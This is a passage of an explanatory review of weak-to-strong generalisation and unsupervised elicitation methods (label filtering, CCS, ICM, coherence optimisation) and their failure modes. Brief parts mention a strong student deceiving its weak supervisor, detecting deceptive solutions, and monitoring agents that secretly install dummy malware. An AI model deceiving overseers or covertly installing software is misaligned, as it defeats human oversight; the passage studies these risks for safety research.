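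Filtered weak labels can beat true labels because the filter also changes which questions the student trains on. When the researchers kept the filtered chess puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the Qwen3 14B student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The "true labels" column shows results for a training set of the same size, so a student trained on better-chosen questions can exceed them.

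Like OpenAI's team, the researchers also tried a chain of models, each supervising the next, from Qwen3 0.6B up to 14B. The final student solved 48.2% of the chess puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model and 46.1% when it learned from an 8B supervisor outside the chain. Without filtering, the chain reached 39.1%. Each new supervisor needs its own predictor, so a chain uses true labels at every step.

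### Using the student's own answers

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* bases the decision on whether the student already knows the answer. Its researchers collect the student's answers to ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers, and train the student to predict whether it will answer a given question correctly. On a new question, if the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the training label. Otherwise the student gets the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions:

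label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × average label of similar questions

If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and similar questions average 0.8, the student trains on 0.35. The adjustment is small, so most of the method's effect has to come from the student's own answers.

With Qwen 14B as the student, the method had the highest PGR on all three test sets:

| Supervisor | Test | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
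|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (reading) | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (common sense) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The method's lead over the best of six alternatives ranged from less than 0.1 to 2.4 points of accuracy. Some of the gain also comes from the true labels on ARC. In one variant, the student learned to predict its own correctness but never used the predictions to choose labels. With the Qwen 1.8B supervisor, this training alone raised accuracy on SciQ from 88.1% to 90.0%, and the full method reached 90.6%. The pattern was similar on BoolQ. Choosing and adjusting the labels accounted for more than half of the improvement only on CosmosQA.

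### How far the predictors transfer

Both methods train a predictor where true labels exist and use it where they don't, so they depend on the predictor working on unfamiliar questions. The evidence suggests that it does when the new questions resemble the old ones:

| Whose correctness | Trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's | MMLU | SciQ | 0.78–0.85 |
| Supervisor's | MMLU | Social IQa (social situations) | 0.69–0.76 |
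| Supervisor's | Chess | Multiple-choice questions | 0.56 |
| Student's | ARC | SciQ | 0.89 |
| Student's | ARC | Winogrande (ambiguous sentences) | 0.64 |
| Student's | ARC | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.48 |

The last figure is slightly worse than guessing, although a predictor trained on GSM8K itself reached 0.69. Moreno Cencerrado and Gonzalvez Hawthorne (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a similar limit in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They predicted correctness from hidden states before the model began answering. Predictors trained on trivia generalised to other sets of factual questions but generalised poorly to mathematical reasoning.

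*Trust Functions* reports a higher average AUC of 0.92 for transfer from MMLU with the Qwen3 supervisor, but the average includes scores of 0.997 or more on OpenBookQA and two parts of ARC. These are probably not fair tests, because MMLU comes with about 100,000 extra training questions that its makers gathered from other benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA, and the paper gives 100,000 as the size of its MMLU data. The predictor may therefore have seen the true labels of many questions it later scored. OpenBookQA accounts for most of the OLMo2 13B student's gain on general knowledge. On SciQ and Social IQa, filtering still beat random selection for all eight students, but by only 0.2 to 2.5 points.

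Hidden states may also add less than these results suggest. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, though half of the conclusions didn't follow. A predictor using its hidden states had an AUC of 0.96, but comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89. In an 8B model, the hidden states improved on that comparison by only 0.008. When models wrote free text, predictors using ten visible features of the answer matched or beat those using hidden states on new data.

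The experiments on general knowledge fit this finding. When the supervisor was shown five worked examples first, ranking labels by its confidence came within 0.6 points of the trained predictor for every Qwen3 student. The predictor had a larger advantage with the bigger OLMo2 students, but the possible overlap with MMLU makes that advantage hard to interpret.

### Agreement between supervisors

Developers with several supervisors can look for agreement among them instead of training a predictor on true labels. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) does this for reasoning about genes. The student learns to grade each step of an argument about, for example, whether switching off one gene changes the activity of another. Paying experts to label millions of steps would be too expensive, so the weak labels come from a language model with three different prompts and from three models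 that try to complete the argument from that step. These labellers have the correct final answer but not the correct grade for each step.

Each step gets two scores. The first measures how much its labellers agree, and the second averages that agreement over the 20 most similar steps. A step whose labellers disagree can still have a high second score if they agree about similar steps. Dividing each score into high and low gives four classes of reliability, and training can ignore the labels in any chosen class.

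Training only on steps with two high scores, about 62% of the labels, worked about as well as training on all of them when the student was tested on a type of cell it hadn't seen. Adding steps whose labellers disagreed but whose neighbours were clear improved the results. Training on a separate selection of 100,000 arguments, balanced across the four classes, gave an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for all 351,000 arguments. The selection therefore saved a lot of training data but improved quality only slightly. When another model wrote the arguments, training on the full set gave better results.

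*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps every label but makes the student less certain where there is little evidence. The student produces a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible different probabilities are, instead of one probability for each answer. For a yes-or-no question, the distribution has two parameters. Values of 8 and 2 give "yes" an average probability of 0.8, and so do 80 and 20, but the larger values represent much more certainty about that average. Training fits the distribution to all the supervisors' answers and penalises strong evidence for answers that the weak labels mark as wrong.

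They used this Bayesian method on SciQ together with the confidence loss. With three supervisors, PGR was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for averaging the supervisors' losses and 0.71 for the best single supervisor. With five supervisors, it was 0.83, compared with 0.75 for averaging. Without the confidence loss, the Bayesian method did slightly worse than averaging with five supervisors, so its advantage depends on the confidence loss.

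### Learning hard questions from easy ones

A supervisor is usually right more often on easy questions, so a filter that looks for correct labels will mostly keep easy ones. Suppose a supervisor labels 600 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 400 hard ones with 50% accuracy:

| | Easy labels | Hard labels | Overall accuracy | Correct hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 600 (540 correct) | 400 (200 correct) | 74% | 200 |
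| After filtering | 500 (490 correct) | 20 (15 correct) | 97% | 15 |

The labels are now much more accurate, but filtering has also removed 185 of the 200 correct labels on hard questions. Suppose the student would score 92% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones without filtering, and 97% and 55% with it. On a test with the original mix of questions, filtering would raise the student's average from 79.2% to 80.2%, but it would make the student worse for developers who need it for the hard questions.

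The mathematics experiment in *Trust Functions* shows how strongly the filter can favour easy problems. The easiest band of problems made up 12% of the pool but 57% of the labels kept from Qwen3 1.7B. The hardest band made up 32% of the pool but only 3% of the labels kept. The filter removed almost all the problems in that band, and only three of the 14 solutions it kept were correct.

A small student can benefit just from training on easier examples. When the researchers chose weakly labelled puzzles at random, but with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set, Qwen3 1.7B improved from 22.1% to 24.8% in chess, while the 14B student fell from 38.1% to 35.9%. The larger student still improved with the real filter, so the accuracy of the filtered labels more than made up for the easier puzzles.

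Researchers study whether a student can learn to answer hard questions by training on easy ones as a separate problem, called easy-to-hard generalisation. Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. That same year, Sun and colleagues found that reward models could transfer from easy to hard problems even when models trained to write the solutions did not.

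Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They estimated difficulty from the past results of thousands of language models, so a question was hard if only the more capable models tended to answer it correctly. They divided six datasets into ten bands of difficulty, trained seven models on one band at a time and tested them on the others. The models improved mostly on neighbouring bands. Gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and over large differences the models sometimes did worse than before training. Transfer from hard to easy questions was limited too.

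Kordi and colleagues think that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they used only two or three difficulty levels and relied on human judgements of difficulty, which barely match how hard questions are for language models. Their own difficulty bands were small, with about 76 to 1,200 questions each, and the models had already been trained as assistants, so there may have been little left to elicit. But the labels were correct, so label errors can't explain the poor transfer.

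Transfer also depends on what the student has to infer. *MetaLint* (2025) trained a model to find violations of simple coding rules, with the rule described in each prompt, and the model got better at detecting violations of harder rules. When the prompt asked only for "code quality issues", a model trained on the same 50,000 examples scored zero on the harder rules. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that models transferred a procedure to more complex cases more easily than to the same kind of problem in a different format. This may be one reason the predictor trained on chess failed on multiple-choice questions.

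Keeping some questions at every level of difficulty seems safer than keeping only the easiest. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students learned from a teacher's feedback on their own answers, and those given only very easy or only very hard problems generally did worse than those given a broad mix. A filter could keep this mix by selecting the best labels within each band of difficulty, though even the best labels in the hardest bands may be mostly wrong. The outcome would also be hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that developers would need either a way to evaluate the hard task directly or a theory that reliably predicts transfer to it.

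### Confident mistakes

Filters work best on mistakes that come with some sign of doubt. A supervisor with a misconception may be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, and other supervisors may share the misconception. Suppose 1,000 weak labels include 700 correct ones, 200 scattered mistakes and 100 mistakes from one misconception. A filter keeps 500 of the correct labels, 10 of the scattered mistakes and 90 of the mistakes from the misconception. Accuracy rises from 70% to 83%, but the share of labels that reflect the misconception also rises, from 10% to 15%. Nearly all the mistakes the filter removed were scattered ones, which the student was most likely to correct anyway.

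Agreement between supervisors can't expose an error they share. The two supervisors in the earlier example, who answered 0.3 and 0.7, differ by 0.4 whether the true answer is 0.5 or 0.8, but they share an error only if it is 0.8. Li and Cai prove more generally that differences between supervisors reveal how their errors differ but not the part those errors have in common.

A predictor trained on true labels can learn to detect a misconception that also appears in its training questions, but may well miss one that appears only in the new domain. If the "true" labels came from people who hold the same misconception, the predictor would learn to treat labels that reflect it as correct. The selective method has the opposite weakness, because a confidently wrong student can replace a correct weak label with its own mistake. Its researchers also warn that a strong student might deceive its supervisor,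 which could make the student's estimate of what it knows unreliable.

A sample of true labels from the new domain would help. *Trust Functions* uses one to choose the lowest score at which to accept a label. If n labels in the sample score above a given threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

With 3,000 labelled chess puzzles, δ = 0.1 and a target of at most 10% errors, the chosen threshold kept about 16% of the labels. About 474 puzzles passed it, which makes the last term of the bound about 0.05, so the observed error rate had to be about 5% or less. The guarantee holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. With a correction for the 3,000 thresholds tried, none met the target, although the error rate on fresh puzzles did stay below 10%. The bound also limits only the overall error rate, so all the remaining wrong labels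 could come from the same misconception.

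## Training a model to agree with itself

A filter that checks labels one at a time can't detect a confident mistake, but comparing answers with one another sometimes can. Mistakes often produce contradictions, whereas true answers never contradict each other because they all describe the same world.

Suppose a model has to order ten historical events by saying which came first in each pair. There are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion ways to answer them, but only 3.6 million describe a possible order. The rest contain a contradiction, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. A model guessing at random would avoid every contradiction about once in ten million attempts, so a consistent set of answers is good evidence that the model isn't guessing.

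Consistency is weak evidence that a model's answers are right. Suppose a model is asked which event came first for every pair of ten events. Its 45 answers are consistent if they match any of the 3.6 million possible orders, but only one of those orders is true. The exact reverse of the true order gets all 45 questions wrong without a contradiction. A model with the wrong date for one event can also make several mistakes that are consistent with each other. Consistency is therefore necessary for truth but not sufficient, and a consistency-based method needs some other way to choose between consistent sets of answers. In practice, the choice comes from the pretrained model.

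### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used consistency to read answers from a model's activations without labels. (Collin Burns was later the first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong study.) The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the model unchanged and trains only a linear probe. It relies on the single rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

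For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers put two texts through the model, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record the activations for each. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word. The probe turns each result into a probability that the text is true, and training minimises

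loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5, much as OpenAI's confidence loss does.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
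| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. A probe that gets every question wrong therefore does as well in training as one that gets every question right. The researchers suggest that conjunctions could show which probe is right, since "A and B" is true only when both parts are. In their tests, they used whichever reading scored higher.

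CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any tendency to favour one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels gave 83.7%. When the wording of the prompt changed, accuracy varied about half as much with CCS as with direct questions.

Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions answered wrongly. Most models were largely unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's activations seem to contain correct answers that it doesn't output. However, a prefix of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar prompt, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop. CCS also lost its robustness when it used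 activations from the decoder, the later part of the model, where its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

A simpler method that ignores the consistency loss did nearly as well. It takes the difference between the two activations for each question and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Classifying questions by that direction alone gave 70.1% accuracy. The researchers concluded that truth is salient, meaning that it is one of the main ways the paired activations differ. But the result also suggests that this salience, and not the consistency loss, accounted for most of the original method's accuracy.

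### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimise the CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if a question contains an even number of words and 0 otherwise. Suppose a probe gives p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Its two probabilities always sum to 1, so the first term of the loss is 0. One of them is always 0, so the second term is also 0. The loss is therefore at its minimum, even though the probe's answers depend only on whether the number of words is even.

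They also proved a version for probes that are not fully certain. Any probe can be made to report a different feature by replacing p with 1 − p on the questions where the two features differ, and this doesn't change a symmetrical form of the loss.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A linear probe may be unable to represent an arbitrary feature. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one experiment they asked about the sentiment of film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, instead separated the prompts perfectly by their last word.

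Those words are unlikely to appear in real data, so the next experiment used an opinion. Each prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whom everyone copies, and stated whether she thought the review was positive. The probes classified the prompts by Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have been detecting a belief, because a probe that detected only whether the final word matched the one in Alice's opinion would give the same result.

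In a third experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice answered correctly except about companies, because of her dislike of capitalism, but it never stated her opinion on the question at hand. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer about companies and correct answers about everything else. PCA mostly gave the true answers here, so the consistency loss offered no protection beyond what PCA provided.

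More logical rules would probably exclude features like "Banana". They would be less effective at excluding features that represent a person's beliefs, since those beliefs also follow negation and most other rules of logic. Representing what many different people think would help a model predict human writing. Burns argued in 2022 that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many such features, covering political groups, superstitions, cultures and famous individuals.

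The number of candidates may matter less than which ones they are. If each true label halved the list, ten labels would be enough to find one feature among a thousand. The human simulator is the hard case because the evaluator can't supply the labels that would rule it out.

Without such labels, a probe finds whichever feature is most salient. CCS removes the most salient difference between the paired texts, which is their last word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS then implicitly assumes the next most salient difference is knowledge.

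### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues respond to this criticism by adding a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that the pretrained model can predict from one another, and then trains the model on them. It scores a set of labels as follows:

mutual predictability = sum over all questions of log P(label | question, all the other labelled questions)

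score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure P, the researchers put the other labelled questions in the model's prompt and record the probability it gives to the label being checked. They start with α at 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

A model might have to label four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. In each pair, one claim must be true and the other false, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them favour good behaviour in one pair and bad behaviour in the other. No single idea of harmlessness explains these, so each label is a poor predictor of the rest. The other two labellings each follow a single idea, but one of them calls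 lying and cheating more harmless. The model has already learned what "harmless" means, so it assigns that labelling a lower probability. ICM can therefore reject labels that are consistent but reversed, which CCS can't do.

No computer could try every labelling of a thousand or more questions, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few questions, usually eight, and resolve any contradictions.
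2. Pick a question, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical connection to questions that already have labels.
3. Give it the label the model finds most likely in view of all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent way of labelling the two questions and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the changes if the score has risen. If it has fallen by d, keep them with probability exp(−d ÷ T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

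The last step lets the search escape from a poor set of early labels. With the paper's settings, it accepts a 5-point drop in the score about 61% of the time at the start and about 2% of the time after a thousand steps. Step 2 can also pick a question that already has a label, and so correct an early mistake. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one dataset dropped only moderately.

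Wen and colleagues tested ICM with pretrained Llama 3.1 models on four tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges solutions to school maths problems. In TruthfulQA, it judges claims about common misconceptions, and in Alpaca, it decides which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. The fourth task is to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives accuracy after training on each set of labels, except for CCS, which trains a probe:

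| Task | True or human labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% (true) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (true) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Blog author's gender | 80.5% (true) | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

On Alpaca, each human training label came from one person, while each test answer was the majority view of four people. ICM's advantage there means that the student matched the majority view more often when trained with ICM than when trained on individuals' labels, but nobody knows how often the majority was right.

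The blog task is closer to the situation that motivates weak-to-strong research, because the model is much better at it than people are. The human annotators labelled only 53.8% of the training examples correctly, and using their labels failed to bring out the model's full ability. Those labels contained no contradictions, so a check for contradictions would not have flagged them.

ICM failed to find the researchers' pretended preference for poems about the sun. Labels that follow the model's own idea of a good poem are just as coherent as labels that follow that preference, and the model can predict them far more easily. A high score therefore doesn't show that ICM has found the concept its users had in mind.

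The team also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Prompts can't hold thousands of long conversations, so the team divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and relabelled the part they had left out. When labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was most confident in. They used the resulting labels, for 5,000 pairs of replies, to train a reward model, then trained the assistant against it with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained in the same way with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher for chat and safety and lower for maths and code.

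Another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants, which is not the same as checking their answers. When the team tested the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better than the one trained with ICM. On two difficult test sets, the model trained on human labels reached 66%, while most of the others were close to chance. ICM did beat training on only 512 human labels, by 6%.

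### What simpler methods achieve

Some of ICM's success comes from the choice of tasks. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to match ICM without measuring mutual predictability. One of their methods, bootstrapping, asks the model for its guesses, puts them in the prompt as examples, and asks again. Another resolves contradictions among the guesses and trains the model on what is left.

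On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model's accuracy within a point of what it achieved with correctly labelled examples, so the model apparently needed to see little more than the task's format. On GSM8K, the model reached about 61% with random labels and about 68% with true labels, and two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of the gap. Training on the model's own guesses, after removing contradictions, nearly matched training on true labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

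These comparisons used fewer than 3,000 training examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many, and training on all of them with true labels raised accuracy by about 10 points. The simple methods gained little or nothing from the extra data, and some fell to around 50–55%, so matching true labels on a small training set doesn't show that a method will match them on a larger one. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't run ICM on the full datasets, so it may have the same weakness.

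They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA results. The consistency check treated two answers to a question as compatible only if their predicted labels matched when their true labels matched and differed when their true labels differed. For a question whose candidate answers were all false, the check in effect revealed that the answers were either all true or all false, so the model could label the rest after spotting one obvious falsehood.

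Reproducing ICM proved difficult. With the official code and settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without true labels wouldn't know to stop at the peak. But Wen and colleagues report that one of their team independently replicated the findings with different code and a different model, so the problem may lie in implementation details.

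Their experiments also suggest that logical rules matter less than the method's name implies. Removing the rules only moderately reduced performance on TruthfulQA, but they were crucial on Alpaca, where the search without them almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues see mutual predictability as the main reason for ICM's success.

### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers by adding them one at a time:

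coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

By the rules of probability, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set, and the order of the answers makes no difference. (For real language models this is only approximately true, since they are sensitive to order.)

In their example, a model guesses which sauce someone puts on burgers and which on fries. It assigns a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both. The other 70% is split equally between four combinations without mayonnaise: mustard or something else on the burger, with ketchup or something else on the fries. If each question is answered separately, mayonnaise is never the best guess, because mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries each have a probability of 35%. But mustard and ketchup together have a probability of only 17.5%, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent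 pair of answers.

An efficient code uses about log₂(1/P) bits for something with probability P, so the most coherent answers are also those with the shortest description under the pretrained model. Mayonnaise with both takes 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51.

Penalising long descriptions is an old way to stop a model from fitting noise in its labels, and it makes a consistency objective conservative as well. Consider the KL penalty that keeps a student near its prior. If the student settles on one definite set of answers x, and the pretrained model gives that set the probability π₀(x), the penalty is log₂(1/π₀(x)), which is exactly the description length of x. Rewarding coherence is therefore the same as penalising distance from the pretrained model, provided that the distance covers all the answers together. Adding up a separate penalty for each answer can reverse the ranking:

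| Answers | Separate penalties, added up | Penalty on the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise, mayonnaise | 3.47 bits | 1.74 bits |
| Mustard, ketchup | 3.03 bits | 2.51 bits |

A student trained with the joint penalty can therefore move away from its most likely answer on every question while staying as close as possible to the pretrained model's predictions as a whole.

ICM's objective is close to this one, but coherence predicts each answer from the ones before it, whereas mutual predictability predicts each answer from all the others. This difference affects how conservative the method is. Suppose the model assigned only a 1% chance to someone having mayonnaise with both, and no chance to their having it with only one. Each answer would then predict the other with certainty, so mutual predictability would be perfect, but the description would grow to 6.6 bits. ICM can therefore favour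 answers to which the pretrained model assigns a very low probability, as long as they imply one another.

The theory also says how far to trust a coherent set of answers. Suppose L is its description length and someone checks its accuracy on N randomly chosen questions with true labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every possible set of answers at once,

difference between accuracy on those questions and on all questions ≤ √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) ÷ 2N]

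With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the true accuracy of a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe is within about 10 percentage points of its measured accuracy. For a set that takes 1,000 bits, the margin is about 32 points. If the labels came from a weak supervisor, the bound would apply only to how well the answers predict the supervisor's labels.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They take a pretrained model to be the closest approximation available, and therefore the best prior by this measure. They note that a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others in practice, and they did not directly compare their method with other kinds of regularisation. Extending the result to methods that use no labels depends on a conjecture.

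The assumption about the pretrained model is the weakest point for weak-to-strong generalisation. Pretraining fits a model to what people write, which is a good guide to the truth only where people are mostly right. More precisely, Qiu and colleagues require the true answers to have a shorter description than the average for answers sampled from the model. In the sauce example, that average is 2.28 bits. If the person uses mustard and ketchup, the true answers take 2.51 bits to describe, so the condition fails, and maximising coherence gives the wrong answer to both questions. Even when the condition holds, some false set of answers could have a shorter description than the true one.

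They consider the objection that their method might settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that most such theories contradict much of what the model learned in pretraining, and so have long descriptions. This is plausible for a theory that contradicts well-known facts, but less reassuring for a misconception that most of the training text shares. They leave open whether coherence can identify the truth.

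In one of their experiments, a one-billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths questions based on its other answers. Over 40 rounds, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy peaked at 45.9% on average, but finding the peak requires true labels. In another experiment, which they describe as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones. The answers became more alike until the model was explaining photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Its answers had converged on one persona, which made them easier to predict from each other but no more accurate.

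Coherence may be more useful for detecting lies. Qiu and colleagues told GPT-5 to write both honest solutions to hard maths problems and incorrect but convincing ones. Qwen3 0.6B, which is far too weak to follow the mathematics, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each solution separately. But the honest solutions helped it predict one another more than the deceptive ones did, and this separated the two groups. Deception requested in a prompt may be easier to catch than deception a model has learned in training.

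### Removing the favourable conditions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier datasets made these methods look better than they are, because no feature was more salient than truth, the training examples were balanced between true and false, and every question had a definite answer that the model could give. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tested a range of methods on them with Llama 3.1 models.

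The study's methods included CCS, PCA, asking the model directly, and bootstrapping, which it used instead of ICM because bootstrapping needs much less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. The study also trained a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, to test whether it would generalise to harder tasks.

| Missing property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
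| Truth is the most salient feature | Maths, with a professor's answer in the prompt | Most methods lose over 10 points |
| | Maths, with extra punctuation in one solution | Most stay within 5 points |
| | Maths, with one solution in a different tense | Most stay within 2 points |
| | Political statements: is this accurate? | All but the PCA ensembles follow political leaning more than accuracy |
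| | News comments: is this sexually explicit? | All but bootstrapping follow toxicity at least as closely |
| Balanced training examples | Maths, all solutions correct | CCS and PCA do much worse |
| | Maths, all solutions wrong | CCS and PCA do as well or better |
| | Computer commands, 99% or 100% safe | AUC of 0.75 or less, except for the easy-label probe with the 70B model (0.87) |
| Every question has an answer | Maths mixed with political opinions | AUC on maths above 0.8 for some, but all are overconfident about the opinions |

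To make something more salient than truth, Canavan and colleagues gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to a maths problem, and attributed the answer in one of them, chosen at random, to a professor. This repeats the Alice experiment on a task that requires reasoning. The tests on political statements and news comments are more natural because they add nothing to the text. Nearly every method still sorts statements mainly by whether they are left-wing, even though the prompt is a question about whether a statement is factually correct.

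They infer from these results that political leaning is more salient to the model than accuracy. This is reasonable, but they identify the more salient feature by which one the methods pick up. Nobody has an independent measure of salience that would predict whether a method will pick up truth rather than another feature on a new task.

The poor results on correct solutions come from how CCS prepares its data. If every solution is correct, every text ending in "True" is true and every text ending in "False" is false. Subtracting each ending's average therefore removes the difference between true and false as well as the difference between the two words. By the same argument, we should expect failure when every solution is wrong, but CCS and PCA did well there, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

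The commands came from AI agents that were either doing a routine task or secretly installing dummy malware. Real monitoring data would contain few attacks or none, so some training sets had 99% or 100% safe examples. The probe trained on number comparisons wasn't trained on these examples, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the 8B one, for which CCS scored 0.75 on balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's own summary, attributes weak scores even on balanced data to distractions such as length. The dataset may also have been too easy. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have scored well by recognising which model wrote the commands.

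For the last test, a good method would give extreme scores to maths solutions and middling ones to opinions about, say, gun rights. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths:

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) ÷ Var(all scores)

This is 50% if a method scores both kinds of question the same way and approaches 100% if it spreads out only the maths scores. Every method without true labels for the task stayed below 60%. CCS had mostly learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapping was good at maths but came to mark all politically liberal answers as correct.

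They tried two ways to do better. The first was to combine many probes, in case one of them had found the truth. They used 128 or 256 probes, either random or taken from PCA, and reversed any that disagreed with the group more often than not. The second was to use easy labels, either by adding them to the CCS loss or by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided picking up political leaning, but they still picked up toxicity in the news comments. No combination worked reliably across the tests. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes normalising different clusters of activations separately, but this made no appreciable difference to the professor problem.

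Some of the researchers' choices favoured the methods they tested. For example, they used true answers to decide which direction meant "true" in probes trained without labels. Other choices may have been unfair to related approaches, since the researchers didn't run ICM itself, any method that fine-tunes the model, or any that uses weak labels. A weak supervisor who can tell accuracy from political leaning even slightly better than chance would supply information that all the purely unsupervised methods lacked.

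Developers would be unlikely to notice failures like these, because they need such methods most where they have no true labels to test them with. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A method could do well on every maths benchmark and still fail at that task without anyone realising until something went badly wrong.

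## Methods found by automated researchers

Researchers can combine probes, filters and priors in far more ways than they have time to test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), a team led by Jiaxin Wen, who was also first author on the ICM study, gave this search to nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The team asked them to find ways of training a strong student on weak labels so that it does as well as it would with true labels.

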